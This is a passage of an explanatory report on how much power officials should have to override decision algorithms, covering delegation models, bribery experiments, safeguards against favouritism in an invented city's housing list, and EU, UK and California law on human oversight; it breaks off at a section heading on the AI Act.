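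## How much power to override should a system allow?

Economic theory suggests that an organisation should usually let an official depart from its rule, but only within limits. The limits should be tighter the more biased she is, and looser the more relevant information she has that the system lacks. The best-known models assume that she will use the system however little power she has to override it, so they leave out one of the main reasons for allowing overrides, which is that officials may be more willing to use a system they can override.

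### A ceiling on generosity

Economists call the organisation the principal and the official the agent. The principal can't see everything the agent sees or pay her according to what she decides. It can only choose in advance which decisions she may take. Bengt Holmström set out this problem in *On The Theory of Delegation*, and *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) describes his standard example.

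Suppose the invented city also pays hardship grants. An applicant's true need, *t*, is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €400, and only the caseworker knows it. The city wants to pay *t*. The caseworker is soft-hearted and wants to pay *t* + *b*, where *b* is her bias. For each of them, the harm from a payment grows with the square of its distance from the amount they want to pay, so an error of €100 is four times as bad as one of €50.

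The city does best if it lets her pay whatever she likes up to a ceiling of €400 – *b*, where *b* is her bias. If her bias is €100, the ceiling is €300. She then overpays everyone who needs less than €200 by €100 and pays everyone else €300, which is what they need on average.

With this ceiling, the average squared error is about 6,700. It would be 10,000 without a ceiling, and about 13,300 if the city ignored her and paid everyone €200. A limited power to decide is therefore better than full power or none.

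The payments she actually makes run from *b* to 400 – *b*, a range of 400 – 2*b*. Anesi and Seidmann explain that as her bias grows, this range shrinks and eventually disappears. At a bias of €200, she would pay everybody €200, which the city could do without her. But if true needs varied from €0 to €800, the same bias would leave her a range of €400, because her information advantage over the city would be much larger. Her discretion depends on how large her bias is relative to that advantage.

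Sometimes a system should forbid some intermediate amounts as well as set a ceiling. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) show in *Optimal delegation* that a single unbroken range is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Anesi and Seidmann find that if need comes in only a few distinct levels, the principal should also forbid some compromises. Their example is a jury that suspects murder but can't agree, and convicts the defendant of a lesser crime that nobody thinks he committed. Similarly, a caseworker who would willingly give €100 to someone with no real need might hesitate if her only choices were €400 and nothing.

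Holmström's example doesn't fit a waiting list very well, because a caseworker who added ten points to every application would leave the order unchanged. The danger on a list is that she favours some applicants over others.

### When the official likes some people more

In *Selecting Applicants*, Frankel (2021) studied this kind of bias in hiring. A firm has to hire a fixed share of a large pool of applicants. Everyone can see the applicants' test results, but only the manager sees how they do at interview, which takes her no effort. She cares about their quality, but she also likes or dislikes some of them for reasons that don't matter to the firm. The firm can restrict whom she hires but can't pay her for hiring well.

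Suppose a manager is equally keen on two applicants with the same test result, but one impressed her and the other merely charmed her. No contract of this kind can make her treat them differently, so the firm has to decide how far to trust her enthusiasm in general.

The working-paper version, *Selecting Applicants* (Frankel, 2019), gives a simple answer for the case where quality, test errors and personal likings all follow bell curves. Among applicants with the same test result, let *i* be the variation in the manager's ratings that comes from her private information, and *p* the variation that comes from her personal likings (both measured as variances). The share of her enthusiasm that the firm should believe is

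*i* / (*i* + *p*).

If *i* is 3 and *p* is 1, an applicant she rates 4 points above another is on average 3 points better for the firm. If *p* rises to 9, the average difference is only 1 point.

Frankel proves that the firm should fix the share of applicants the hiring manager may accept at each test result, with a higher share at higher results. The more biased or less informed she is, the more closely that share should follow the test, and if her private information is worthless, the firm should rely on the test alone.

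An easier way to get the same outcome is to let the manager hire anyone she likes, as long as the average test result of the people she hires doesn't fall below a set floor. Suppose ten flats become free in the invented city, and the ten highest applicants average 80 points. The city lets the caseworker pick any ten applicants who average at least 76. Her exceptions can then lower the group's total by up to 40 points. Replacing Daniel, who has 85 points, with Vera, who has 60, uses 25 of them.

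Under this rule, she can still favour Vera, but she has to choose between Vera and strangers who may have a serious need that the formula leaves out. A caseworker who doesn't care about strangers will use all 40 points on favours, but she can't use more than that.

The city probably doesn't know which kind of caseworker it has. Frankel shows that, under some further conditions, a single floor is still the best rule for a firm that is unsure about its manager. Well-informed managers and biased ones will both go down to the floor, and the others will stay above it. If the firm knows how well informed the manager is and is unsure only about her bias, it gains nothing by letting her choose the average and should fix it instead. Uncertainty about how much an official knows can therefore be a reason to give her more choice, but uncertainty about her honesty is not.

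These proofs assume a very large number of applicants. Frankel also tried the rules on groups of 12 to 96 applicants, a third of whom were hired. The floor still achieved a large share of the best possible result, and did better than a separate quota for each band of test results. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2011) arrived at similar rules for a principal that knows nothing about the agent's preferences and wants to protect itself against the worst case. Such a principal may do best to make the agent rank the cases, or to give her a quota or a budget.

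### Stakes and penalties

A fixed limit is only one way to restrain an official. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, asked what happens when a firm also punishes her. In their model, a supervisor reports on a worker whom she likes or dislikes, and her report affects the worker's pay. The firm has some information of its own, and fines her according to how far her report differs from it. She then exaggerates by

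liking × stakes / penalty,

where "liking" is how much she cares about the worker's pay, "stakes" is how much her report changes it, and "penalty" is how steeply the fine rises.

Doubling the stakes doubles the exaggeration, unless the firm also doubles the penalty. This is another reason to doubt that the Indonesian village leaders would have shown the same restraint over something as valuable as a flat.

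Prendergast and Topel show that where favouritism does more harm than good, a firm should give extra weight to measures that nobody can manipulate, such as years of service, even though this ignores some of what supervisors know. The same argument supports giving points for waiting time on a housing list. Waiting time is a crude measure of need, but a caseworker can't easily exaggerate it.

The firm should not make the penalty as high as possible, because a supervisor who loses money whenever she disagrees with her employer will start guessing what it already believes. An earlier version, *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1993), warns that monitoring supervisors can create "yes men". If the city punished every departure from its formula, its caseworkers would stop reporting what the formula had missed.

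The paper's most surprising result is that favouritism can benefit a firm. Supervisors enjoy having power over other people's pay, so the firm can pay them less in return. Prendergast and Topel prove that if the only harm from favouritism is less predictable pay for workers, the firm should set workers' incentives as though favouritism didn't exist and pay workers more to make up for the risk.

That result doesn't carry over to public services. Nobody pays Daniel for the risk that a caseworker will favour her cousin, and a city should not count the caseworker's enjoyment of power as a benefit.

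### Giving people a reason to pay attention

All these models assume that the official gets her private information without effort. In practice she may have to visit a home or read a long file. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, argued that giving an agent more authority encourages initiative, but the principal loses some control. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted Aghion and Tirole's model to a choice between a person and an AI system.

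The organisation gives either the person or the AI the final say, and the other advises. The AI sometimes identifies the organisation's best option and otherwise finds nothing. The person can also learn what the options are, and is more likely to succeed if she works harder. If she succeeds, she prefers an option that is worth less to the organisation than its best one.

Suppose the best option is worth 10 and the person's favourite is worth 8. The AI succeeds 50% of the time. If the person has the final say, she works hard and succeeds 80% of the time. When she fails, she follows the AI's advice, so the average value is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 7.4. If the AI has the final say, she knows it will often make her work irrelevant, so she works less and succeeds only 50% of the time. The average value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 8 = 7.0.

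The person should have the final say in this example, but only because having it makes her work harder. If she succeeded 50% of the time in either case, giving her the final say would be worth 6.5, while giving it to the AI would still be worth 7.0. If her favourite were worth 5 or less, the AI should have the final say, no matter how hard she was willing to work.

Athey and colleagues also show that an organisation can sometimes gain by using a less reliable AI, or one whose choices the person dislikes, because she then has more reason to do the work herself. A housing office could hardly defend giving applicants less reliable scores to keep its caseworkers alert. The best choice also depends heavily on how strongly people's effort responds to the authority they have, and the paper contains no data on this.

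The design of a system can also affect how biased an official is. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) asked people to estimate how well others had done on a maths test. Those who saw a combined average for men and women predicted that women would do worse, although women had done better. When they saw separate averages, the gap between their estimates for men and women disappeared. These preliminary results suggest that an organisation can correct some mistaken beliefs instead of taking away the official's discretion. Better information won't prevent deliberate favouritism, such as a caseworker helping her cousin.

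### Adding uptake

In all these models the official uses the rule or algorithm she is given. Real officials may ignore it, and in most experiments people used an algorithm more when they could change its results. An invented example shows how this gain in use compares with the harm from favours.

Suppose using an algorithm is worth 10 units more per case than having the official decide without it. If officials can't override it, they use it in 50% of cases, so it adds 5 units per case on average. If they can override it, they use it in 70% of cases.

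Of the cases in which they use it, they make honest overrides in 8%, at an average cost of 5 units each, because honest overrides often make decisions worse. In another 2% they do favours, which cost 40 units each. The average value per case is

0.7 × (10 – 0.08 × 5 – 0.02 × 40) = 0.7 × (10 – 0.4 – 0.8) = 6.16.

On these figures, the override is worth having because it adds 1.16 units per case. If honest overrides improved decisions by 5 units each, as they might where officials have good private information, the value would rise to 6.72.

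The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, before the override stopped paying.

| Input | Assumed value | Override stops paying at about |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake with overrides | 70% | 57% |
| Uptake without overrides | 50% | 62% |
| Favours, as a share of cases where officials use the algorithm | 2% | 6.1% |
| Cost of a favour | 40 | 123 |
| Honest overrides, as a share of the same cases | 8% | 41% |
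| Cost of an honest override | 5 | 26 |

The net benefit of the override depends most on uptake. If uptake with the override fell short of our assumption, a shortfall of less than a fifth would be enough to eliminate that benefit, whereas favours would have to become three times as common or three times as costly. A rise in uptake of 7 percentage points, as in the Zurich experiment, would barely cover the costs.

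An office can easily measure its uptake, but it may have no idea whether favours make up 2% or 6% of cases. The share of favours could therefore be the more dangerous number in practice, even though the result is less sensitive to it than to uptake.

Favours can also reduce uptake if people find out about them. Suppose a scandal cuts uptake from 70% to 55%, perhaps because honest caseworkers no longer want to use the system. The value per case falls to 0.55 × 8.8 = 4.84, and the city would have done better without the override. Favours had already reduced the value by 0.56 units per case before the scandal, and the fall in uptake reduces it by another 1.32, more than twice as much. The size of the fall in uptake is a guess, because the experiments on uptake didn't test the effect of exposed favouritism.

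### A narrower override, or none

We can use the same calculation to compare a wide override with a narrow one. In the Mechanical Turk forecasting study, people were almost as willing to use a model when they could change its forecasts only slightly as when they could change them more. Suppose a tight limit on overrides reduces uptake from 70% to 68%, but also reduces the loss per favour from 40 units to 10. The value is then 0.68 × (10 – 0.4 – 0.2) = 6.39, compared with 6.16 for the wide override.

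The narrow limit would also block large exceptions that people deserve. If 1% of the cases called for an exception worth 30 units that only the wide override allowed, the wide override would be worth 0.7 × (8.8 + 0.3) = 6.37, almost the same as the narrow one. As in Holmström's model, a wider range is worth having only if the benefit of officials' knowledge about unusual cases outweighs the extra room for favours.

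The calculation also assumes that officials are free to refuse the algorithm. If the city could make them use it without overrides, it would get the full 10 units. Even if all the favours moved into the data, at the same rate and with the same loss, it would still get 9.2. An organisation that can enforce the use of its algorithm therefore needs a reason other than uptake to allow overrides, such as private information.

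An order to use an algorithm may be hard to enforce. Senegal's tax officials were less likely to carry out audits that an algorithm had chosen, and the vending-machine workers in Tokyo mostly ignored their algorithm.

### What the sum leaves out

Suppose the city handles 10,000 cases. With the original figures, officials use the algorithm in 7,000 of them and do 140 favours. The override still gains the city 11,600 units overall. Daniel may be one of the people who lost a home to somebody's friend, and his loss counts only as part of the 40 units subtracted for each favour. Four more uses of the algorithm elsewhere would offset that loss in the total without giving him a flat.

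Frankel's model has the same limitation. The firm wants the best hires on average, so a rejected applicant matters only if she was better than the person hired instead. That may be acceptable for a firm, but a public body has obligations to each person on its list.

The total also depends only on the number of favours, so it would be the same if all 140 people who lost out belonged to one ethnic group. No increase in uptake should justify such an arrangement. The city should first rule out any system that denies people equal treatment, and use the total only to choose among the rest.

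Rights can also be a reason to allow an override. If Vera's father really is coming home in a wheelchair, somebody should have the power to take that into account, even if having that power doesn't make caseworkers use the formula more often.

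## Which safeguards limit favouritism without removing the override?

Stopping officials from dealing repeatedly with the same people is the safeguard with the best experimental support. In a laboratory bribery game, this cut harmful decisions by two thirds. Requiring a second official to agree did much worse, and in one experiment pairs of officials were more corrupt than officials who decided alone. Most other safeguards are supported only by argument or a single case.

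A safeguard also has to leave caseworkers enough freedom to override decisions that they keep using the system and applicants accept the results. The bribery experiments didn't measure caseworkers' use of the system or applicants' acceptance.

### Capping the size and number of overrides

An office can limit how far a caseworker may change a result, how often she may do it, or both. For example, it might let her add at most 5 points to an application, and do so at most 12 times a year. The points limit reduces how much each favour can help an applicant, and the yearly limit reduces how many favours she can do.

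Judging by the forecasting experiments, both kinds of limit seem compatible with high uptake. But the quota in those experiments was half of all cases, far more than a housing office would want to allow.

A quota might even improve honest overrides, because officials would save them for the strongest cases. A field experiment on loan reviews gives this some support. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers, reports that evaluators made decisions worse when they disagreed with the algorithm too often. Overrides helped when evaluators used them mainly in cases where the algorithm seemed to contradict itself. However, the researchers varied whether evaluators could see the main signals behind a recommendation, not how many times they could override it, so a quota might not make people as selective.

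A quota also doesn't stop a dishonest caseworker from favouring her friends. She can save all 12 exceptions for them and tell strangers she has run out. An honest colleague has to turn away a thirteenth family in serious need. Either caseworker can get round the cap on the size of an exception by ticking the illness box, which is worth 40 points, eight times the cap.

### Listing the grounds and writing down the reasons

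A closed list of grounds limits the reasons that can justify an exception. It works best when someone outside the office can confirm the facts. For example, a hospital can confirm that an applicant's father has started using a wheelchair. A specific ground also makes it easier to find other applicants with the same claim.

The evidence for this safeguard comes from individual cases. It can fail, as it did in the organ allocation system, where some staff entered false reasons and hardly anyone checked them.

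Making officials fill in a long form could increase the share of exceptions that are favours. Suppose a caseworker makes 20 exceptions a year, of which 4 are favours. The office then requires a two-hour form for each exception. She stops making 8 of her 16 honest exceptions but gives up only one favour, because she cares more about her friends. Favours are now 3 of her 11 exceptions, up from 20% to 27%. A better safeguard would be to require one document that is easy to get only if the need is real.

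A closed list of grounds also excludes needs that nobody foresaw, which are much of the reason for having an override. Adding an "other" ground solves this, but officials could also use it to justify favours that fit none of the listed grounds. An office could keep the "other" ground and have more people review each use of it.

### A second approver

Under the two-person rule, also called the four-eyes principle, an official can't act unless a colleague agrees. The usual argument for it is that if each of two officials would independently agree to one corrupt deal in four, both would agree to only one in sixteen.

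*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the rule with 192 participants at the University of Munich. A participant playing the briber could send an official up to 12 points, which the researcher tripled. The official could reject the bribe, or accept it and then decide whether to do the favour. The favour gave the briber 16 points, but took 4 points from the official and 24 from outsiders, who were either other participants or a medical charity. The instructions used neutral language and never mentioned bribery. The same people played together for ten rounds.

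Some bribers dealt with a single official and others with two who decided jointly. The two officials first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they disagreed even after that, the less corrupt choice stood, so either official could veto a corrupt deal.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official, 42% with two officials who split the bribe, and 47% with two who each received the full bribe.

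Schikora explains that a corrupt deal is weak because the briber pays first and can't go to court if the official keeps the money and does nothing. In a single round, the official earns more by keeping the money without doing the favour. Over ten rounds, both sides can earn more if she does the favour and the briber keeps paying. Pairs of officials seem to have understood this better than individuals did. They were more likely to do the favour in return for a large bribe, and in their messages the profit motive crowded out concern for outsiders. Bribers also paid more when two officials had to share the money, an average of 4.2 points compared with 3.2.

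These percentages are uncertain because each version of the game had only 12 to 24 groups. The game also left out much of what might make a second approver useful. Both officials received money from the same briber, neither could report the other, and nobody could get caught. An approver who gets no share of the bribe has less reason to agree to the favour.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Horten reports in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle* that an experiment by Frank and colleagues also found more corruption with two people. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) instead required two people on the briber's side to agree. This made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. The result is more useful to companies that want to stop their staff from paying bribes than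 to a housing office, where one applicant can ask for a favour without anyone's permission.

Intermediaries may also weaken the rule. Ying, Yuan and colleagues (2019) point out that intermediaries commonly arrange corrupt deals. Their experiment was designed around intermediaries who know the lowest bribe an official will accept. An agent who has dealt with every approver in a housing office could know this too.

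A second approver needn't stop honest overrides. At the child-maltreatment hotline, workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. How well the rule works probably depends on who the second person is. A deputy who relies on the caseworker's goodwill, or has to approve her boss's request, is a poor choice. Preventing the two from talking before they decide also seems sensible, although Schikora didn't test pairs who couldn't communicate.

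### Paying the official either way

In an experiment on why bribes work, Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2016, *Bribery*) had two participants compete for a prize and let them bribe the referee who chose the winner. Bribes distorted the referee's decision when the referee could keep only the winner's bribe, but not when the referee kept the bribes regardless of who won.

The referees seem to have wanted the money rather than felt obliged to return a favour, since a sense of obligation should have let a larger bribe sway them in both versions. When they got the money whichever competitor they chose, they had no reason to choose the worse one.

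An organisation can limit favouritism by weakening the link between a decision and what the official gains from it. The bank whose loan officers kept re-entering applicants' data could have paid them a fixed salary instead of rewarding them for lending more. A panel can keep its members' votes secret from applicants, so that someone who bribes a member can't tell how she voted. This makes it harder to make the payment depend on her vote. Auditors should still see the votes.

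These measures change only financial incentives, so they don't remove a caseworker's motive to favour her cousin when she wants the cousin to have a home.

### Random reviewers who don't know the applicant

If a computer picks the reviewer at random after a request arrives, the applicant can't choose whom to approach. If the city has 20 reviewers and only one would do Vera a favour, her request has a 5% chance of reaching that reviewer.

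The best evidence that randomly assigning cases to officials can limit favouritism comes from Madagascar's main port, where an outside contractor made the assignments. This worked until IT staff found a way round it, so the assignment system needs as much protection from manipulation as the decisions themselves.

Taking assignments away from managers can delay work. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment in which analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency were randomly given lists of cases drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. Analysts with the algorithm's lists finished 5 percentage points fewer of their cases on time. A likely reason is that managers know which analyst suits which case. Some cases also came with a suggested completion date, which raised the share finished on time by about 4 points.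 A housing office could perhaps offset most of the delay by suggesting dates too, although a random draw might cause longer delays than Peru's algorithm did.

Hiding applicants' names should make deliberate favouritism harder and might also reduce unconscious bias. But housing files contain a lot of personal detail. A reviewer will recognise her cousin's case without a name if she knows that the cousin has spent six years in an overcrowded flat and has a father in hospital, or if the cousin has phoned to describe the case.

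A reviewer who has never met the family also lacks the private information that justifies many overrides. The caseworker who saw the damp in Vera's kitchen has to describe it to the reviewer, and can describe a friend's damp more vividly than a stranger's. Photographs would help. Participants in the uptake experiments could make changes themselves, so it's unclear whether caseworkers would like the system as much if they could only propose changes.

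### Rotating staff

Rotation moves officials between posts so that they don't build long relationships with the people who want things from them. In 1998 the German federal government issued a directive to introduce regular rotation in areas prone to corruption. *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (Abbink, 2004) tested the idea in a bribery game.

The working-paper version, *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999), describes the design. A firm could offer an official a bribe of up to 9 talers, the game's currency, which was worth three times as much to the official if she accepted it. She then chose between an honest option, which paid her and the firm 36 talers each, and a corrupt one, which paid her 30 and the firm 56 but took 3 from each of the 16 other participants. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings and drop out.

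In an earlier experiment, 18 fixed pairs had played this game for 30 rounds. Abbink recruited 54 new participants and had the computer rematch firms and officials every round, so a firm didn't know which official it was facing. The average bribe fell from 2.93 talers in the fixed pairs to 1.65, and the share of rounds in which officials chose the corrupt option fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. Officials took fewer bribes because firms offered less, but they were also less likely to do the favour after receiving an offer.

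Later experiments agree that staff rotation makes officials less corrupt, but they differ on whether it discourages firms from offering bribes. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, Bühren (2020) found that officials in both countries returned bribers' favours less often under rotation, when they were matched with strangers. German participants playing firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Firms offered bribes just as often under rotation, but the officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions.

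Abbink's version of rotation was extreme because it gave applicants a new official at every meeting, which no office can do. Real officials also aren't anonymous, so one who moves to another post can introduce her contacts to her successor. Family ties survive rotation too, and these experiments provide little evidence about favouritism towards relatives because they studied bribery between strangers.

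According to Abbink, rotation also means paying for training, having officials who know their current cases less well, and perhaps paying higher salaries to people who can do several jobs. Familiarity with cases matters particularly for overrides, and a caseworker who changes districts every year will know less about each family. A city could avoid much of this by leaving caseworkers where they are and rotating the people who review their requests.

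Rotating officials would also address a weakness in the two-person rule. In Schikora's experiment, the officials faced the same bribers for ten rounds, which gave everyone time to build trust. Two approvers who change with every case might do much better, but neither experiment combined rotation with joint approval.

### Telling the people who were passed over

Publishing overrides lets outsiders look for patterns. US transplant organisations made fewer overrides around the time the government launched its dashboard, but other federal measures began in the same period, so we can't attribute the drop to publication alone.

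Another safeguard is a notice to the person who lost out. Daniel has a strong reason to look closely at the decision, and he may have heard things in the neighbourhood that no auditor would know. The city could tell him that it moved another applicant ahead of him because a member of that household had become disabled, and explain how to appeal. It wouldn't have to reveal Vera's name or her father's diagnosis.

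An official can avoid triggering a notice by changing the data before the computer ranks the applicants. The city should therefore also notify Daniel when a late change to anyone's data moves him out of first place. Publishing detailed reasons creates another problem, because it shows applicants and their agents which stories succeed.

Notices could make people less willing to accept decisions, since the Hamburg experiment suggests that suspicion alone can do so. Daniel might have been happier not knowing, but he should still be told, because he can't challenge a favour he never hears about. A city that introduces notices should expect complaints to rise at first, even if its staff are honest.

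### Appeals instead of requests

People can request an exception only if they know whom to ask. Washington's school chancellor privately decided which of the people who reached her would get one. The city later required officials to consult its ethics board about such requests, and then barred them from making any. An appeal, by contrast, is open to everyone on the list, with the same form and deadline for all. Appellants have to argue that the office got a fact wrong or misapplied a rule, and someone who didn't make the original decision considers the argument.

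An appeals system also keeps a record of refused appeals, which is the best evidence of whether the successful ones received special treatment. But the case for appeals rests almost entirely on argument rather than empirical evidence. People with lawyers or well-informed friends will also write better appeals, and a caseworker can tell a relative what to say.

Appeals often come too late as well. Once Daniel has moved in, the city can hardly move him out, so it might leave flats empty until the deadline for appeals has passed. If it lets 500 flats a year and holds each one for ten days, that is equivalent to leaving about 14 flats empty all year. Holding only the flats affected by an exception, perhaps 60 of them, would be equivalent to leaving fewer than two empty.

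Replacing requests with appeals would probably keep much of the gain in acceptance among applicants, who rated a procedure as fairer when a human could sometimes change the result. It would keep less of the gain among caseworkers, because someone else would have the power to override decisions.

### Assuming that overseers may fail

Laux argues that, when choosing safeguards, institutions should plan both for overseers who lack the skill to correct an AI system and for those who have reasons to correct it badly, such as boredom, commercial pressure or self-interest.

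Laux takes the idea from theorists of democracy, who noticed that people can trust a government partly because its institutions don't rely on trust. Elections let voters remove bad leaders, and a jury of twelve is harder to corrupt than a single juror. Laux derives six principles for human oversight: it should be justified by evidence that it works, overseers should serve limited terms, groups should make important decisions, no institution should have too much power, overseers should be accountable, and the process should be transparent.

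The principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes it harder for the firms they inspect to win them over, but may move them on just as they become good at the job. Laux notes that two people are almost always too few to improve a decision by pooling their judgement, so a second approver may guard against dishonesty without reducing mistakes. In larger groups, members can amplify each other's errors.

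Laux makes an argument about institutions but does not report a test of them. The Hamburg result is a reason to doubt that such safeguards will win people's trust quickly, though they may earn it over several years, which a short experiment couldn't detect.

Heavy controls can lead reviewers to approve decisions without checking them properly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this "approval fatigue" in people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps and ask for permission along the way. After approving many requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A housing officer who countersigns every allocation could easily develop the same fatigue and approve a colleague's favour without noticing it.

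Blame can have a similar effect. Züger and colleagues warn that some organisations include a person in an automated process so that someone is liable for the result. If a reviewer gets into trouble only for departing from the formula, she will probably follow it. Reviewers may not notice that their checks do little good. In Sele and Chugunova's study, participants who could adjust forecasts were more confident in their predictions, although these were less accurate.

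The objection is strongest against controls that apply to every case. If each of the city's 4,000 applicants needed two approvals, 12 reviewers would each read about 670 files a year, nearly all of them unremarkable. If only 150 requests for large exceptions needed two approvals, each reviewer would read about 25.

Reviewers also need working conditions that help them think. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on the companies that supply AI systems, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own view, so a reviewer should read the documents before the recommendation. They also suggest rotating overseers so that they stay attentive. An office could occasionally include a test file with an obvious flaw to check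 whether reviewers are reading the files.

### The safeguards compared

Recent field experiments have mostly tested whether to involve a human or what information to give them. For example, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave customers of a large European savings bank investment advice from an AI system alone or from AI and a human together (*My Advisor, Her AI and Me*). That comparison can't show how closely the bank should supervise the human. In the table, "tested" means researchers measured the safeguard's effect on corruption, and "argued" means the case for it rests on reasoning, theory or examples.

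| Safeguard | Does it limit favouritism? | Likely way round it | Does it keep the gain in acceptance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on size or number | Argued | Change the data, or save exceptions for friends | Tested for uptake: yes, even with small adjustments |
| Closed grounds and written reasons | Argued | Pick a plausible ground | Untested |
| Second approver | Tested in laboratories: mixed, and sometimes harmful | Collude, or defer to a colleague | Untested |
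| No gain from a particular result | Tested in a laboratory: yes, for bribes | Do favours for family | Untested |
| Random assignment | Tested at one port: yes, until staff evaded it | Tamper with the assignment | Untested |
| Hidden identity | Argued | Recognise the file | Untested |
| Rotation | Tested in laboratories: yes, for bribes | Pass contacts to a successor | Untested |
| Publication | Weak field evidence | Change the data instead | Untested |
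| Notice to people passed over | Argued | Change the data before the ranking | Untested, and may lower it at first |
| Appeals instead of requests | Argued | Coach the appellant | Probably for applicants, less so for caseworkers |

### A design for the city's flats

The invented city can combine several of these safeguards, since a way of getting around one may not work on another. The design below is inferred from the evidence, and the city would have to test it.

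Each of the 40 caseworkers keeps a small override, which lets her add up to 5 points to an application, on a listed ground, up to five times a year. This preserves some direct control, which seems to be what makes people willing to use an algorithm. Even if every caseworker abused every override, they would make only 200 small changes a year to a list of 4,000.

For a larger exception, she sends a request with supporting documents from outside the office. The city's audit department, which has no part in housing, runs the software that picks two of the 12 reviewers at random. The reviewers work in other districts and serve for a year. The two selected read the documents with names removed, decide separately, and learn who the other reviewer was only afterwards, if at all.

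If the two reviewers disagree, the city could refuse the request or ask a third reviewer. Suppose that an honest reviewer approves 80% of deserving requests and 10% of undeserving ones, and that reviewers' mistakes are independent.

| | Both must agree | A third reviewer settles disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving request succeeds | 64% | 90% |
| Undeserving request succeeds | 1% | 3% |
| Undeserving request succeeds when one of the first two reviewers is corrupt | 10% | 19% |

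Adding a third reviewer saves about a quarter of deserving requests from rejection, but makes it almost twice as easy for a corrupt reviewer to get a favour through. The city should probably accept this trade-off, because random assignment makes it unlikely that Vera's request will reach a reviewer she has bribed. If a third of the 150 requests need a third opinion, each reviewer reads about 29 files a year.

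The city also has to protect its data, or people will do favours by changing the data instead of making exceptions. The illness box stays empty until a doctor's letter arrives directly from the surgery. If somebody changes an applicant's data in the month before an offer and the change affects who comes first, the file goes to a reviewer, just as an exception does.

When an exception moves someone ahead of Daniel, he receives a notice stating the ground for it and has ten days to appeal to a panel that includes none of the original reviewers. The city holds the flat in the meantime. Vera can appeal in the same way if the reviewers refuse her. Each quarter, the city publishes how many exceptions it granted and refused on each ground, and the audit department looks at who made the requests.

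If Vera has bribed the caseworker and has no special need, the caseworker can send a persuasive request but can't easily supply a letter from a hospital. If the caseworker misread a letter, two people who read it afresh will probably notice the mistake.

Most safeguards fail in the remaining case, where Vera is the caseworker's cousin and her father really is coming home in a wheelchair. The documents are genuine, so honest reviewers will approve the request. The city can't tell whether the caseworker would have made the same effort for a stranger, but it can make that effort for the other applicants itself. Before it offers the flat, it asks the 20 applicants at the top of the list whether anyone in their household is about to leave hospital with a new disability. If two say yes and send letters, the reviewers compare all three families, and the city adds the question to its application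 form.

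## What does the law require, and does it address favouritism?

The main laws on automated decisions in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California do not require anyone to check whether officials use overrides to do favours. Legislators worried mostly about people accepting a computer's decisions without question, so these laws give people the power to intervene and try to ensure that they can use that power. Rules for monitoring overrides are usually older and come from other fields. The closest to a check for favouritism is in EU banking law, which requires some banks to analyse the results of overrides separately for each employee responsible.

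### When a human has to be involved

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation relying on an exception must still protect the person, for example by letting them ask for human intervention and challenge the decision.

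An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the computer produces. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities say that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some companies that only supply a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and the lender had turned her down. The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

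The ruling gives lenders and credit agencies a reason to show that staff sometimes depart from the score. This could help applicants with unusual circumstances, like the man near retirement whose severance payment the bank's system ignored. But an override made as a favour to a friend is equally good evidence that a person made the decision.

Article 22 would also do little for Daniel. If the city's computer ranks him second and sends out the offers by itself, he may be able to demand that a person look at his case. If a caseworker moves Vera ahead of him, a person has already made the decision, so Article 22 probably doesn't apply. He would have to rely on the ordinary rules for challenging a council's decisions.

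The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, allows organisations to make most significant decisions automatically if they inform the people affected and let them comment, challenge the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. An English council that gives points for illness therefore has a strong reason to keep a person involved, and their involvement must be "meaningful".

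California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement more precisely. A person counts as involved only if she can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use automated systems for significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing or jobs, have until January 2027 to comply. Californians can generally opt out of automated decisions, but a business may often offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead.

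California's three conditions require a reviewer to pay attention and have real power to change the result. Someone doing a favour usually meets them. For example, a caseworker who studies a file carefully and then changes the result to help her cousin meets all three.

### What the AI Act adds

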